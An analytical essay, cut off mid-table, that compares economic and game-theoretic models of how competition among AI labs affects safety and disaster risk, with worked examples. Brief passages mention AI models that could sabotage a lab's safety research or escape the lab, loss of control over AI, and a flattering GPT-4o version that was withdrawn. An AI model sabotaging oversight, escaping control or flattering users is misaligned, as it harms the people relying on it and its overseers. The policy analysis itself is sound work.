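In October 2026, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, was still five points below Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had at least six months before an open-weight model reached Mythos Preview's score. They had much less time before OpenAI released a similar model, but a lab that runs its own model can filter requests and ban accounts. An open-weight equivalent is more dangerous because its developer permanently loses that control once it releases the weights.

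A few months help more against some dangers than others. Once a company has repaired a software flaw and its customers have installed the update, attackers can no longer exploit it. No update can protect people against a new pathogen in the same way. Six months would help only if governments used them, for example to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA or to improve disease monitoring.

Restricting access to a leading model may also slow the developers trying to catch up. Open-weight developers can learn from a leading model's answers, and they have much less to copy if only selected partners can use it. But most leading models are on sale, so this effect is probably small except in the few cases where a lab restricts access.

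A pause in training has a tighter limit than a restricted release. If open-weight developers are six months behind and keep up their pace, they would catch up six months into a joint pause by the leaders. They might slow down without new results to learn from, and those in China would still be short of chips. Even so, the leaders could not count on staying ahead through a year-long pause.

Open-weight models weaken the effect of a lab's restraint much less when the danger comes from a new model inside that lab. If the model could sabotage the lab's safety research, the lab would reduce the risk immediately by keeping it away from that work, because no open-weight developer would yet have an equally capable model.

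Open-weight models also make concentration less harmful. Researchers can examine them without the developer's permission, and users can keep running them if a leading lab raises prices or withdraws a product. A ban on releasing the most capable models openly would make the leaders' restraint more effective, but it would leave everyone else more dependent on them. An American ban would also not cover many of the strongest open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies.

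## Models from 2013 to 2026: more labs, closer labs and the risk of disaster

Every frontier lab has had close rivals since 2024, but researchers can use mathematical models to study how labs might behave with fewer rivals or a longer lead. They can vary the number of labs in a model and hold everything else constant, but the results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions. The models differ most in their assumptions about how a lab wins and what happens to the labs that lose.

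In each model, the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab can do better for itself by changing only its own choice. All the labs may still prefer a slower and safer race that none of them can bring about alone.

### The leader's margin

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise works safely.

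A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's "enmity" towards rivals. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on Δ, the leading team's margin in capability over the second:

winner's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

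The formula follows from the second team's options. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only with a safety level just below s − Δ, and winning would then be worth that same amount to it. If the second team accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can raise its safety until these two amounts are equal, at s = Δ/e. Above that level, the second team would do better by lowering its own safety and winning.

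With an enmity of 0.8 and a wide margin of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.15. Its expected payoff would then be 0.15, the same as if it let the leader win (0.2 × 0.75). With a narrow margin of 0.08, the leader still wins, but it has to cut its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead, which raises the risk of disaster to 90%.

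Adding teams raises the risk because it narrows the average margin between the top two. The model draws each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. With n teams, the average margin is μ/(n + 1), which is μ/3 for two teams, μ/5 for four and μ/9 for eight.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. The table shows the risk of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, which means that the highest possible capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its safety measures. The middle column is calculated from the model's safety rule because the 2013 report's formula for average risk contains an error.

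| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 8 | 75% | 78% | 78% |

A team that knows no team's capability, not even its own, has to choose one level of safety for every situation, so it can't take extra risks because the race is close. If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If teams know everyone's capability, even a strong leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind.

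These patterns have exceptions. When both enmity and μ are low, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. When μ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak team becomes less likely to win. In the table, though, the number of teams matters more than what they know.

Reducing enmity always lowers the risk or leaves it at zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposes doing this by making it less bad to lose. Labs would promise in advance to give a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If they value these causes as much as their own profits, promising half would cut their effective enmity in half. In the example with the narrow margin, the leader's safety would double from 0.1 to 0.2. The promise would take effect only if every lab signed it,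 so no lab would give up profits alone. But a lab that became rich and powerful enough might break its promise.

### When a small lead does not decide the race

In the 2013 model, even the smallest lead in the final score guarantees victory. Competition between AI labs is much less predictable. OpenAI, for example, lost business customers to Anthropic while leading the ECI.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states that compete over a dangerous technology, with chance playing a part. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applied the model to firms as well. If k is a competitor's performance (its capability minus its safety), A beats B with probability

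1 / (1 + e^(−m(k_A − k_B)))

This is the same S-shaped curve behind the ECI. Here m, the race's decisiveness, determines how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. When m is very high, the model becomes the one from 2013.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that competitors who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close may cut corners to win.

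Suppose m is 5 and one competitor considers cutting its safety by 0.1. The cut raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62% if it is level with its rival, but only from 5% to 8% if it is 0.6 behind. When it is behind, it gains only a quarter as much from the cut, which adds just as much danger if it wins.

Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is. In one simulation in the 2022 draft, full information was more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6. In less decisive races, competitors who knew they were far apart became much more careful, while those who were unsure of the gap could never rule out a close race.

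The draft also allows for losing teams to cause a disaster, not just the winner. This fits AI labs better, since a model in second place is still in use and can be dangerous. When the losers' safety matters too, the overall risk rises because trailing teams tend to cut more corners and each team relies partly on the others to be careful. If neither competitor knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, both choose 45% less safety than they would if only the winner's counted (unless they would have chosen complete safety).

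Public rankings such as the ECI and Arena give labs some of this information. Since early 2024 they have mostly shown the leading labs that a rival is close, and in these models that knowledge raises risk. But the labs don't know what their rivals have yet to release, so their situation falls between public and private information. A lab that overestimates a rival's unreleased system may race harder than it would if it knew the truth.

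A large gap can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, a moderately hostile state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But when rivals are very hostile, a larger gap raises the risk of disaster, according to the 2022 draft's summary. Companies can also respond to a gap by taking more risk, as suggested by Google's plan to do so when it thought it was falling behind in 2022 and 2023.

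### More firms sharing the same resources

These models treat safety as something that slows a team down, but they leave out the budget that speed and safety share. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide scarce resources between the two. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the risk of disaster if it does.

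They found that splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. By moving faster, a firm without rivals only succeeds sooner, while a firm with rivals also improves its chance of beating them. Suppose an industry has 100 researchers. A single firm might assign 50 to safety. Four firms with 25 researchers each might assign only five each, or 20 in total. The industry would reach AGI sooner, but with a higher risk of disaster when it did.

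This result applies best over a short period, when the supply of chips and experienced engineers can't grow much. Over several years, new labs have brought in new money. xAI, for example, bought computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic might never have paid for. Such a lab adds to total resources as well as dividing them, so the fixed-pool result only partly describes its effect.

### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

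The 2026 model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, the risk of disaster is so high that the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

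Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it safely, a disaster costs every firm $300 billion, and the risk of disaster is 40%. The winner's expected value is then −$60 billion (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300). But a firm that stays out still expects to lose $120 billion if its rivals carry on with the same risk. If it joins them and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it gains an expected $12 billion, which reduces its expected loss to $108 billion. Even if its entry raised the risk of disaster to 42%, joining would still be slightly better than staying out. Yet all the firms would be better off if none of them built AGI.

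*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a separate model. If a disaster harms every competitor equally, whoever causes it, the harm cancels out when a competitor compares racing with waiting. In the example, the $120 billion loss counts equally against both choices, which leaves only the $12 billion gain from racing. The loss cancels out completely only if the firm's own decision doesn't change the risk. A firm with no rivals can avoid the whole risk by stopping, but a firm with many rivals can usually avoid only a small part of it.

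UChicago Harris suggests that this could explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster and call for regulation while investing billions in development. Or they may believe that their lab is more careful than its rivals and that its participation therefore makes a disaster less likely. Their public statements and spending fit either explanation.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on whether the market is above the critical size. With few competitors, more resources can lower the risk of disaster because firms can do more safety work while developing AGI faster. Above the critical size, more resources raise the risk.

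Suppose each firm has ten engineers working on speed and five on safety, then hires six more. With few rivals, it might put 13 on speed and eight on safety. With many rivals, it might put 18 on speed and three on safety, because it expects the others to use their new engineers to go faster. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it in a small one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Governments would first need to know which side of the threshold the industry is on. That depends on the value of AGI and the risk of disaster, and nobody can measure either well.

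### How long a lab is willing to wait

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much faster labs develop AI when they compete than when they follow a common rule that limits every lab at once. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

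A delay lets labs learn more about safety before they build each stronger model, but it also prolongs their exposure to the models they already have. In the main version of Gan's model, the first effect is larger, so slowing down reduces the risk. Gan calls the reduction from one more month of delay the value of a month, V, and measures it in cumulative hazard, H. The probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. If V is 8% a month, one more month lowers that hazard by 0.08, and the probability falls to about 73%.

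Suppose N level labs are racing and one considers finishing a month later. The delay has one benefit and two costs for that lab:

- **Less risk.** The delay removes V of hazard from the lab's own research. Each lab causes one Nth of the industry's total, so the risk that the lab itself faces falls by V/N.
- **Later profits.** The lab loses r, the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a payoff is worth when it arrives a month later.
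- **A smaller chance of winning.** The first labs to finish are more likely to win a commercial prize. Contest sensitivity, k, measures how much each month matters. A month's delay reduces the lab's chance of winning by a proportion of k(N − 1)/N. If the prize makes up a share p of the labs' total value, the lab loses k(N − 1)p/N of its expected payoff.

The lab stops slowing down when the benefit of another month equals its cost:

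V/N = r + k(N − 1)p/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V = Nr + k(N − 1)p

The value of a month of delay must equal the discount rate times the number of labs, plus the contest sensitivity times the number of rivals times the prize's share. This sum is the lab's hurdle, the reduction in risk it requires before it will delay another month.

Slowing down is much easier to justify under a rule that applies to all labs. If all labs finish a month later, none falls behind a rival, and together they count the whole reduction in risk. They should therefore keep slowing down until V = r.

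In the main example, there are three labs, the discount rate is 0.25% a month, k is 7.5% a month and the prize makes up half of the labs' total value. The common rule's hurdle is 0.25% a month, while a racing lab's is 8.3%, or 33 times as high. Part of the disaster risk from a lab's speed falls on others, so the lab ignores it. This hazard externality adds 0.5 percentage points to the racing lab's hurdle, and the contest for the prize adds the other 7.5.

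### Two, three and four labs

Adding a lab raises the hurdle because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates and has one more rival from which it could take the prize. The prize becomes a smaller share of the labs' total value, but this only partly offsets the other two effects.

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
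|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Under a common rule, the labs would use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, takeoff would last 69 months, and the probability of disaster would be 6%. The labs could finish with so little research because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, however slowly they develop AI. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by no more than a year, the lowest achievable probability of disaster would be 47%.

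The 75% probability and the 18 months for three labs are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that the labs would use half of their computing power for research, then chose the contest sensitivity that made three racing labs use that share. The figures for two and four labs are results, but they depend on the same assumptions. The model supports the conclusion that more labs can mean a faster race better than it supports any particular probability.

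The result for four labs is especially unrealistic. They use 95% of their computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, leaving none for customers. They lose nothing by this because the model leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff period. Real labs need that revenue to pay for their chips.

### How much is due to the contest

Gan also removes each cause of racing, one at a time. If arriving first no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, three labs use 0.33% of their computing power for research, and the probability of disaster falls from 75% to 12%. This closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule.

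But the effect of removing the contest depends on the order of the two changes. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research while the contest continues, the probability falls to 33%. Removing the contest after that closes only another 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

The order matters so much because the two causes strengthen each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates acts as if every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large. Making labs account for more of that danger would therefore also weaken the contest's effect, even if the prize stayed the same.

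The balance also changes with the level of risk. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of disaster instead of 75%, a racing lab's hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's. The common rule would then lower the probability to about 4%. Removing the contest closes 69% of this smaller gap if done first and 44% on average over both orders, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause on average.

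If the starting probability is below about 12%, the discount rate and the hazard externality alone would push three labs to use more than half of their computing power for research, so no positive value of the contest sensitivity can make them use exactly half. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, but these aren't directly comparable because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff. A reader who considers disaster unlikely could still conclude from this model that competing labs go too fast, but would have less reason to attribute that to the prize.

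### How much a close race matters in Gan's model

The racing labs in Gan's model are level, so the main results concern how many labs compete, not how close they are. The formula for a lab's payoff can also be used to calculate the effect of a lead. If one of three labs is a year ahead of the other two, its chance of winning the prize is 55%, compared with 33% if all three are level. The benefit it gets from the contest by moving one month faster falls only from 2.5% to 2.1% of its expected payoff. It would need a lead of more than three years to have a 90% chance of winning.

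A lead as long as GPT-4's would therefore make a lab only slightly less eager to race. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a leader with a wide enough margin can be completely safe. The results differ mainly because Armstrong and colleagues give the whole prize to whoever is ahead, however small the lead, while in Gan's main example a lab that finishes a year late still has a reasonable chance.

The evidence since 2024 mostly fits a less decisive race. Labs have lost first place and regained it within months, and many customers buy cheaper models or choose a lab for its coding tools. That could change if AI speeds up AI research enough for a lead to grow by itself, because a few months' advantage might then decide the outcome. In Gan's model, doubling the contest sensitivity raises the probability of disaster with three labs from 75% to 81%, while halving it lowers the probability to 49%.

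### Other ways to count the risk

In Gan's main version, the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed, so adding a fourth lab to three makes each one less dangerous. This isolates the effect of competition on the labs' choices, but it's a strange description of reality, since a fourth lab with its own powerful model would probably add a new source of accidents.

Gan therefore also considers a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard at a given speed. The contest's part of the hurdle is then highest with three labs and falls slightly with four, because the prize makes up a smaller share of the labs' total value and a new lab no longer reduces how much of the danger it creates each lab takes into account. If the labs kept the same speed, adding the fourth would raise the probability of disaster from 75% to 84%. Each lab may slow down a little,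 but this removes only part of the increase. Total risk rises with each additional lab in all the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five, but these cases rest on particular assumptions, and Gan doesn't prove that the result always holds.

The two 2026 models also differ in where a new lab's computing power comes from. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among the firms. More labs can increase the risk in both models, which makes the conclusion somewhat stronger, although both reward firms for being first and assume that speed is dangerous.

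Gan's results also depend on holding safety effort constant. Serving customers earns nothing in the model, so labs that could choose their own safety effort would move all the computing power they use for customers into safety research. Gan tests the assumption by making every lab use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The probability of disaster falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs also raise their research share from 50% to 75% because better safety makes speed less dangerous, and this cancels part of the benefit.

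Similarly, if safety research becomes 25% more productive, the labs speed up and offset part of the gain. The probability of disaster falls to 66%, whereas it would have fallen to 63% at the old speed.

The common rule in the model is the best rule for the labs, but not necessarily for the public. It leaves out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, which is a reason to go even more slowly, and the public benefits of better AI, which are a reason to go faster. Gan also assumes that each lab keeps one research share for the whole takeoff period, so labs can't respond as a rival pulls ahead or as new dangers appear. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule does.

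### Publishing every discovery

In Gan's model, labs would stop racing if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. They would then always have the same technology. A lab that did more research would help every rival as much as itself, so it couldn't improve its chance of winning the prize.

Full publication also removes the hazard externality. Suppose one of three labs increases its research. Because the labs share their discoveries equally, everyone's progress increases by a third as much as it would if all three labs did the same. The effects on the lab's own profits and on the danger are also a third as large. The lab therefore compares the full danger of faster progress with the full benefit of earlier profits, as it would under a common rule. The condition becomes V = r, and the labs slow to the same speed as under the common rule.

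Publishing a lab's discoveries affects risk-taking differently from publishing how capable the lab is. In the 2013 model, a leader that learns a rival is close takes more risks because it can still lose. If the leader also had to give that rival each new discovery, it couldn't get ahead by taking those risks.

Real releases come too late and reveal too little to have this effect. DeepSeek published its reasoning method four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models came out. With Gan's contest sensitivity, a head start of that length raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 35%. Labs can also keep their best research private while publishing older work, and a lab that downloads an open-weight model doesn't automatically learn how its developer trained it. Releases like DeepSeek's have helped other labs catch up, but every lab still has a reason to try to get ahead.

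Publishing everything would also help foreign competitors, which Gan leaves out of the model. If they used American discoveries without sharing their own, the race would continue between countries. The disaster in the model is a failure or loss of control over AI, not deliberate misuse, such as a criminal group using published methods to train a model for cyberattacks. Immediate publication could make labs less eager to race while giving such groups more dangerous tools.

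## Models from 2026: when rivals hold back or pay for safety

Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues all assume that labs decide only once how fast or how carefully to work. Real labs change their plans when a rival surprises them. In some other models from 2026, firms can respond to each other, learn from each other's mistakes or lose customers over poor safety, and competition doesn't always make them less careful.

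### Slowing down when a rival can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady, slower rate and sets the capability threshold up to which AI is safe. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow as that firm moves further beyond it. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

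The two patterns of behaviour that matter most are racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level advance only as fast as safety research does, and a firm that is ahead may slow down to let its rival catch up. Which pattern can last depends on the yearly risk from racing. If that risk rises during the race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant yearly risk that would make racing equally bad.

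Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Each pattern is an equilibrium under these conditions:

racing: risk of at most (1 − g)α

pacing: risk of at least (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose safety research moves at half speed, and a firm's profit rises by 20% a year from its own full-speed progress and falls by 10% a year from its rival's. Each firm's profit then grows by 10% a year if both race at full speed and by 5% if both slow to the speed of safety research.

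| Yearly risk from racing | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only | Slowing down together costs each firm 5 points of profit growth, which is more than the risk it removes |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down alone loses 10 points of growth |
| Above 10% | Pacing only | A leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does |

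A leader can reduce the risk on its own because the risk depends only on the most capable model. If the leader slows down at the threshold, there is no danger until its rival catches up and passes it.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect. Suppose the risk is 9% a year and the firms discount future profits by 30% a year, a tenth of the rates in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. If two firms are level at the threshold, pacing is worth 4.00 times their current yearly profit and racing is worth 3.45 times. Suppose instead that one firm is ahead by a year of full-speed work. If it slows down, its rival catches up after two years. If both then race, the leader has given up its lead for two safe years and gets 3.40, slightly less than the 3.45 from racing all along. If both then pace, it gets 3.70.

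Katzke and Futerman (2024) call a similar situation between states a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. They contrast this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, then, credible information about a rival's plans can be enough to prevent a race.

Trust doesn't help when the risk is low enough that both firms prefer racing. A risk of 4% a year adds up to a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years, yet both firms in the example would race, and neither would want an agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh assume firms care only about their own profits. The public, which would suffer most of the harm from a real disaster, could want a slower pace at a much lower level of risk than the firms would.

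Firms can also wait too long to slow down. If the firms in the 9% example are level with each other but already past the threshold, they pause only if safety research can catch up within about 15 months. Their existing models remain dangerous until it does, so during a long pause they would give up growth and still face that danger.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. In the example, if safety research moved at 90% of full speed, pacing would become possible at a risk of 1% a year, and racing would stop being an equilibrium above 2% a year. In Gan's model, labs respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which loses part of the benefit. Here, faster safety research also lets firms move faster, but they give up less growth by staying within the safe limit.

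The model makes cooperation look easier than it would be for real labs. Its firms know exactly where the safe limit is, whereas Anthropic found that tests often failed to show whether an AI model had crossed a danger threshold. It also includes only two firms. Eight labs would probably find it harder to hold back together, since any one of them could restart the race.

### Why hidden models make restraint harder

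The firms also need to see what their rivals are doing. In another version, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm releases a model after a fixed delay and that its rival can't observe the model before release. A firm can therefore pretend to pace while racing in private. If the delay is ten months and safety research moves at half speed, the firm gains a lead worth five months of full-speed work before its rival can react.

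In the same example, pacing can last at a risk of 5.5% a year only if the delay is five months or less. The limit rises to about ten and a half months at 6% and six years at 9%. At 10% or more, pacing can last however long the delay is, because secret racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

In late 2026, labs were privately using stronger models than they had released, so this problem is real. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could let an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research, so rivals would learn of a change sooner. This would work only if the evaluator could tell rivals enough for them to respond.

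This is almost the opposite of the 2013 result, in which knowing each other's capabilities often made teams take more risks. Teams in that model choose their safety level only once, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep responding to each other. Each firm therefore knows that if it speeds up, its rival will notice and may race in return.

Their version with hidden models assumes that a model creates no risk until its developer releases it. But a model that could escape the lab or sabotage its research would be dangerous during the delay too, which is another reason to want outside inspection.

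### Releasing first or letting a rival go first

A firm may also hold back to find out whether its own product is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product immediately or test it for one period before releasing it. If a firm releases an unsafe product, it pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product after one period. A firm that releases a safe product before its rival keeps more than half of the market when the rival enters.

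Suppose the whole market is worth $1 billion in profit per period. Each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe product costs a firm that serves the whole market $5 billion. Tests find every fault. The chance that both products are safe is 72%, rather than the 64% it would be if their risks were independent, because the firms use similar technology.

A firm that releases immediately and alone can expect to lose $200 million in the first period (80% of $1 billion minus 20% of $5 billion). Waiting avoids this loss but may give the rival a head start. The table shows each firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

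| First firm's later market share | Both wait | Release alone | Wait while the rival releases | Both release | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440 | 312 | 368 | 340 | Both wait |
| 70% | 440 | 384 | 296 | 340 | Both wait, or both release |
| 80% | 440 | 456 | 224 | 340 | Both release |

When the first firm to release keeps 80% of the market, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn $340 million each, although they would have earned $440 million each if both had tested first. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

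At 70%, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to do so. Both firms would earn more if both waited, but if one releases early, the other earns $340 million by releasing too and $296 million by waiting. This is partly because firms that release together split the market, and therefore the first period's expected loss. Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both release early a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. The situation is a trust dilemma, like Fudenberg and Koh's middle range.

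Firms are more likely to race when their technology is similar. Being first gives a firm an advantage over its rival only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, and similar products are more likely to be safe together. If the safety of each product were independent and the first firm kept 80% of the market, a firm would earn $472 million by releasing alone and $480 million if both waited. Both firms could then wait, though fear of missing out could still lead them to release. AI labs train their models in similar ways, so the safety of one lab's product is probably far from independent of another's.

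But similarity can also make a firm want to wait. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, tests find only 80% of faults, and the first firm to release would keep 55% of the market. If its rival releases, a firm that waits will learn for certain whether its own product is safe. It can therefore expect to earn $360 million by waiting, compared with $300 million by releasing at the same time. If its rival waits, it can expect to earn $240 million by releasing alone and $220 million by waiting too. One firm therefore releases, and the other learns from the result.

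If tests find 85% of faults instead, waiting together is worth $261 million to each firm. Neither wants to release first, and each would rather the other took the risk of discovering any faults. Yet together they would earn $600 million by releasing immediately, compared with $522 million by waiting.

Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry" because it lowers the firms' combined profit, but it may still be good for the public. They find that if the harm to society is large enough, it is usually best if neither firm releases before testing.

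Liability can align the firms' combined interests with the public's. In the simplest case, a firm should pay the total harm divided by one plus the consumer benefit per dollar of its profit. If consumers gain $2 for each dollar of profit, a firm should pay $5 billion of a $15 billion harm. But liability set at this level doesn't remove the reward for being first. The two firms in the table already face the $5 billion cost, and they still release early when the first firm keeps 80% of the market. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing first-mover advantages and the similarity between products, though they acknowledge that governments may have few ways to do either. They think direct rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be necessary when fear of missing out causes the race.

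Their results apply best to harms that stop when a company withdraws its product. For example, OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and other labs could learn from its mistake. The results apply less well to open-weight models, which a developer can't recall, and to global catastrophes, because a lab that had waited would suffer along with everyone else if a rival's model caused one.

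### Customers who pay for accidents

Many companies build their products on a lab's model, and they may lose customers if it gives bad advice or insults people. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market with one supplier and several such companies competing with each other. Both can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training data. The supplier's data makes the model safer for every company, while a company's own data helps only its own product.

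In Tsoy's model, competition leads each company to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a company with fewer accidents also takes business from its rivals. In an example with four companies, their products have a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When one company lowers its accident costs, two-thirds of the profit it gains comes from the other three, so the industry's total profit rises only a third as much. If accident costs fall in proportion to the amount of safety data, the company chooses 73% more data than would maximise the industry's profit.

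Competition gives a company a reason to be safer than its rivals, but adding more rivals can also reduce how much each company invests in safety. With four companies instead of two in this example, each chooses about 15% less safety data, because each sells less and so gains less from reducing accidents.

The supplier may invest too little in safety because it has to do the work before negotiating a fee with each company separately. Suppose an improvement costs it $1 million and is worth $400,000 to each of the four companies, or $1.6 million in total. If the supplier gets half of that gain, it earns back only $800,000, so it doesn't make the improvement. The four companies would gladly pay the full cost together, but they can't when each negotiates separately.

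Tsoy also finds that the supplier invests more in safety when the companies that buy its model pay for a subscription than when they pay per token. A charge per token raises the companies' cost for each sale, so they sell less and the supplier earns less from making the model safer. AI labs usually charge developers per token, which is the worse arrangement for safety in Tsoy's model.

Tsoy recommends no single remedy. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce total safety investment, but very strict ones can make the technology unprofitable to supply or use. Subsidies would avoid that problem, but taxpayers would pay for them.

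Tsoy's model helps explain why labs work on faults that their business customers notice. We can't learn much from it about preventing disasters, because Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that accidents harm the companies using the AI model.

### Whether labs would race to very low safety

In the unpublished paper *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to race to very low levels of safety. According to the paper's AI-generated abstract, such a race would end in disaster or in a rival controlling the technology, and every lab would have better options. For example, labs could choose at random which of them drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of their work, such as publishing safety research.

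A simple example shows how much labs could gain by agreeing not to race. Suppose two evenly matched labs have cut safety so far that the winner's AI has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. Each lab values its own safe success at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, so each lab's expected value from racing is 0.075. If they instead agree to toss a coin and let the winner develop AI alone, with a 10% risk of disaster, each lab's expected value before the toss is 0.675. Even the lab that loses the toss can then expect 0.45, six times as much as from racing.

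However, the labs would have to keep the agreement. The loser might continue in secret, and the winner might hurry for fear of that. Companies with thousands of employees and contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars also seem unlikely to accept random selection.

Labs may have a reason to avoid very low safety even without an agreement. The essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018) shows that a lab should move resources from safety to speed only if

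(relative fall in its chance of being safe) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if its rival wins)

When safety is already very low, a further cut removes a large share of what remains. Suppose two evenly matched labs each gain one percentage point of winning chance for every point of safety they give up, and neither values the other's success. At a safety level of 10%, cutting another point reduces a lab's chance of being safe by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, but raises its chance of winning by only a fiftieth, from 50% to 51%. Each lab therefore does better by being more careful, and both settle at a safety level of 50%. If they value each other's success half as much as their own, they choose complete safety.

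So labs with this trade-off don't race to the bottom, but a 50% risk of disaster would still be terrible. The result also depends on how much cutting safety raises a lab's chance of winning. If each point of safety given up adds five points to that chance instead of one, labs that place no value on a rival's success settle at 10% safety, close to the outcome Ord considers unlikely.

I find no better reply than one in a comment on the essay.

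The commenter argues that labs' worst incentives come from the money and power they gain with each slightly stronger model, over what may be hundreds of rounds. A lab then makes many small choices, each bringing a clear profit and adding very little danger, and never has to choose a 50% risk all at once. If each round carries a 0.5% chance of disaster, the chance of a disaster reaches 39% after 100 rounds. This account fits the labs' frequent releases better than a single race to a finish line does.

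### What each result depends on

An essay in TIME lists facts that could change the nature of the race, including how much a slower pace improves safety, whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, and how others respond. The models differ in their assumptions about these facts.

| Model | Prize | Risk | Timing | Who bears the harm | Assumption behind the main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
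| Armstrong and colleagues | Everything goes to the winner | Depends on the winner's safety | One choice | All teams | The smallest lead wins |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Being first to AGI | Falls with safety spending | One choice | All firms | More firms share fixed resources |
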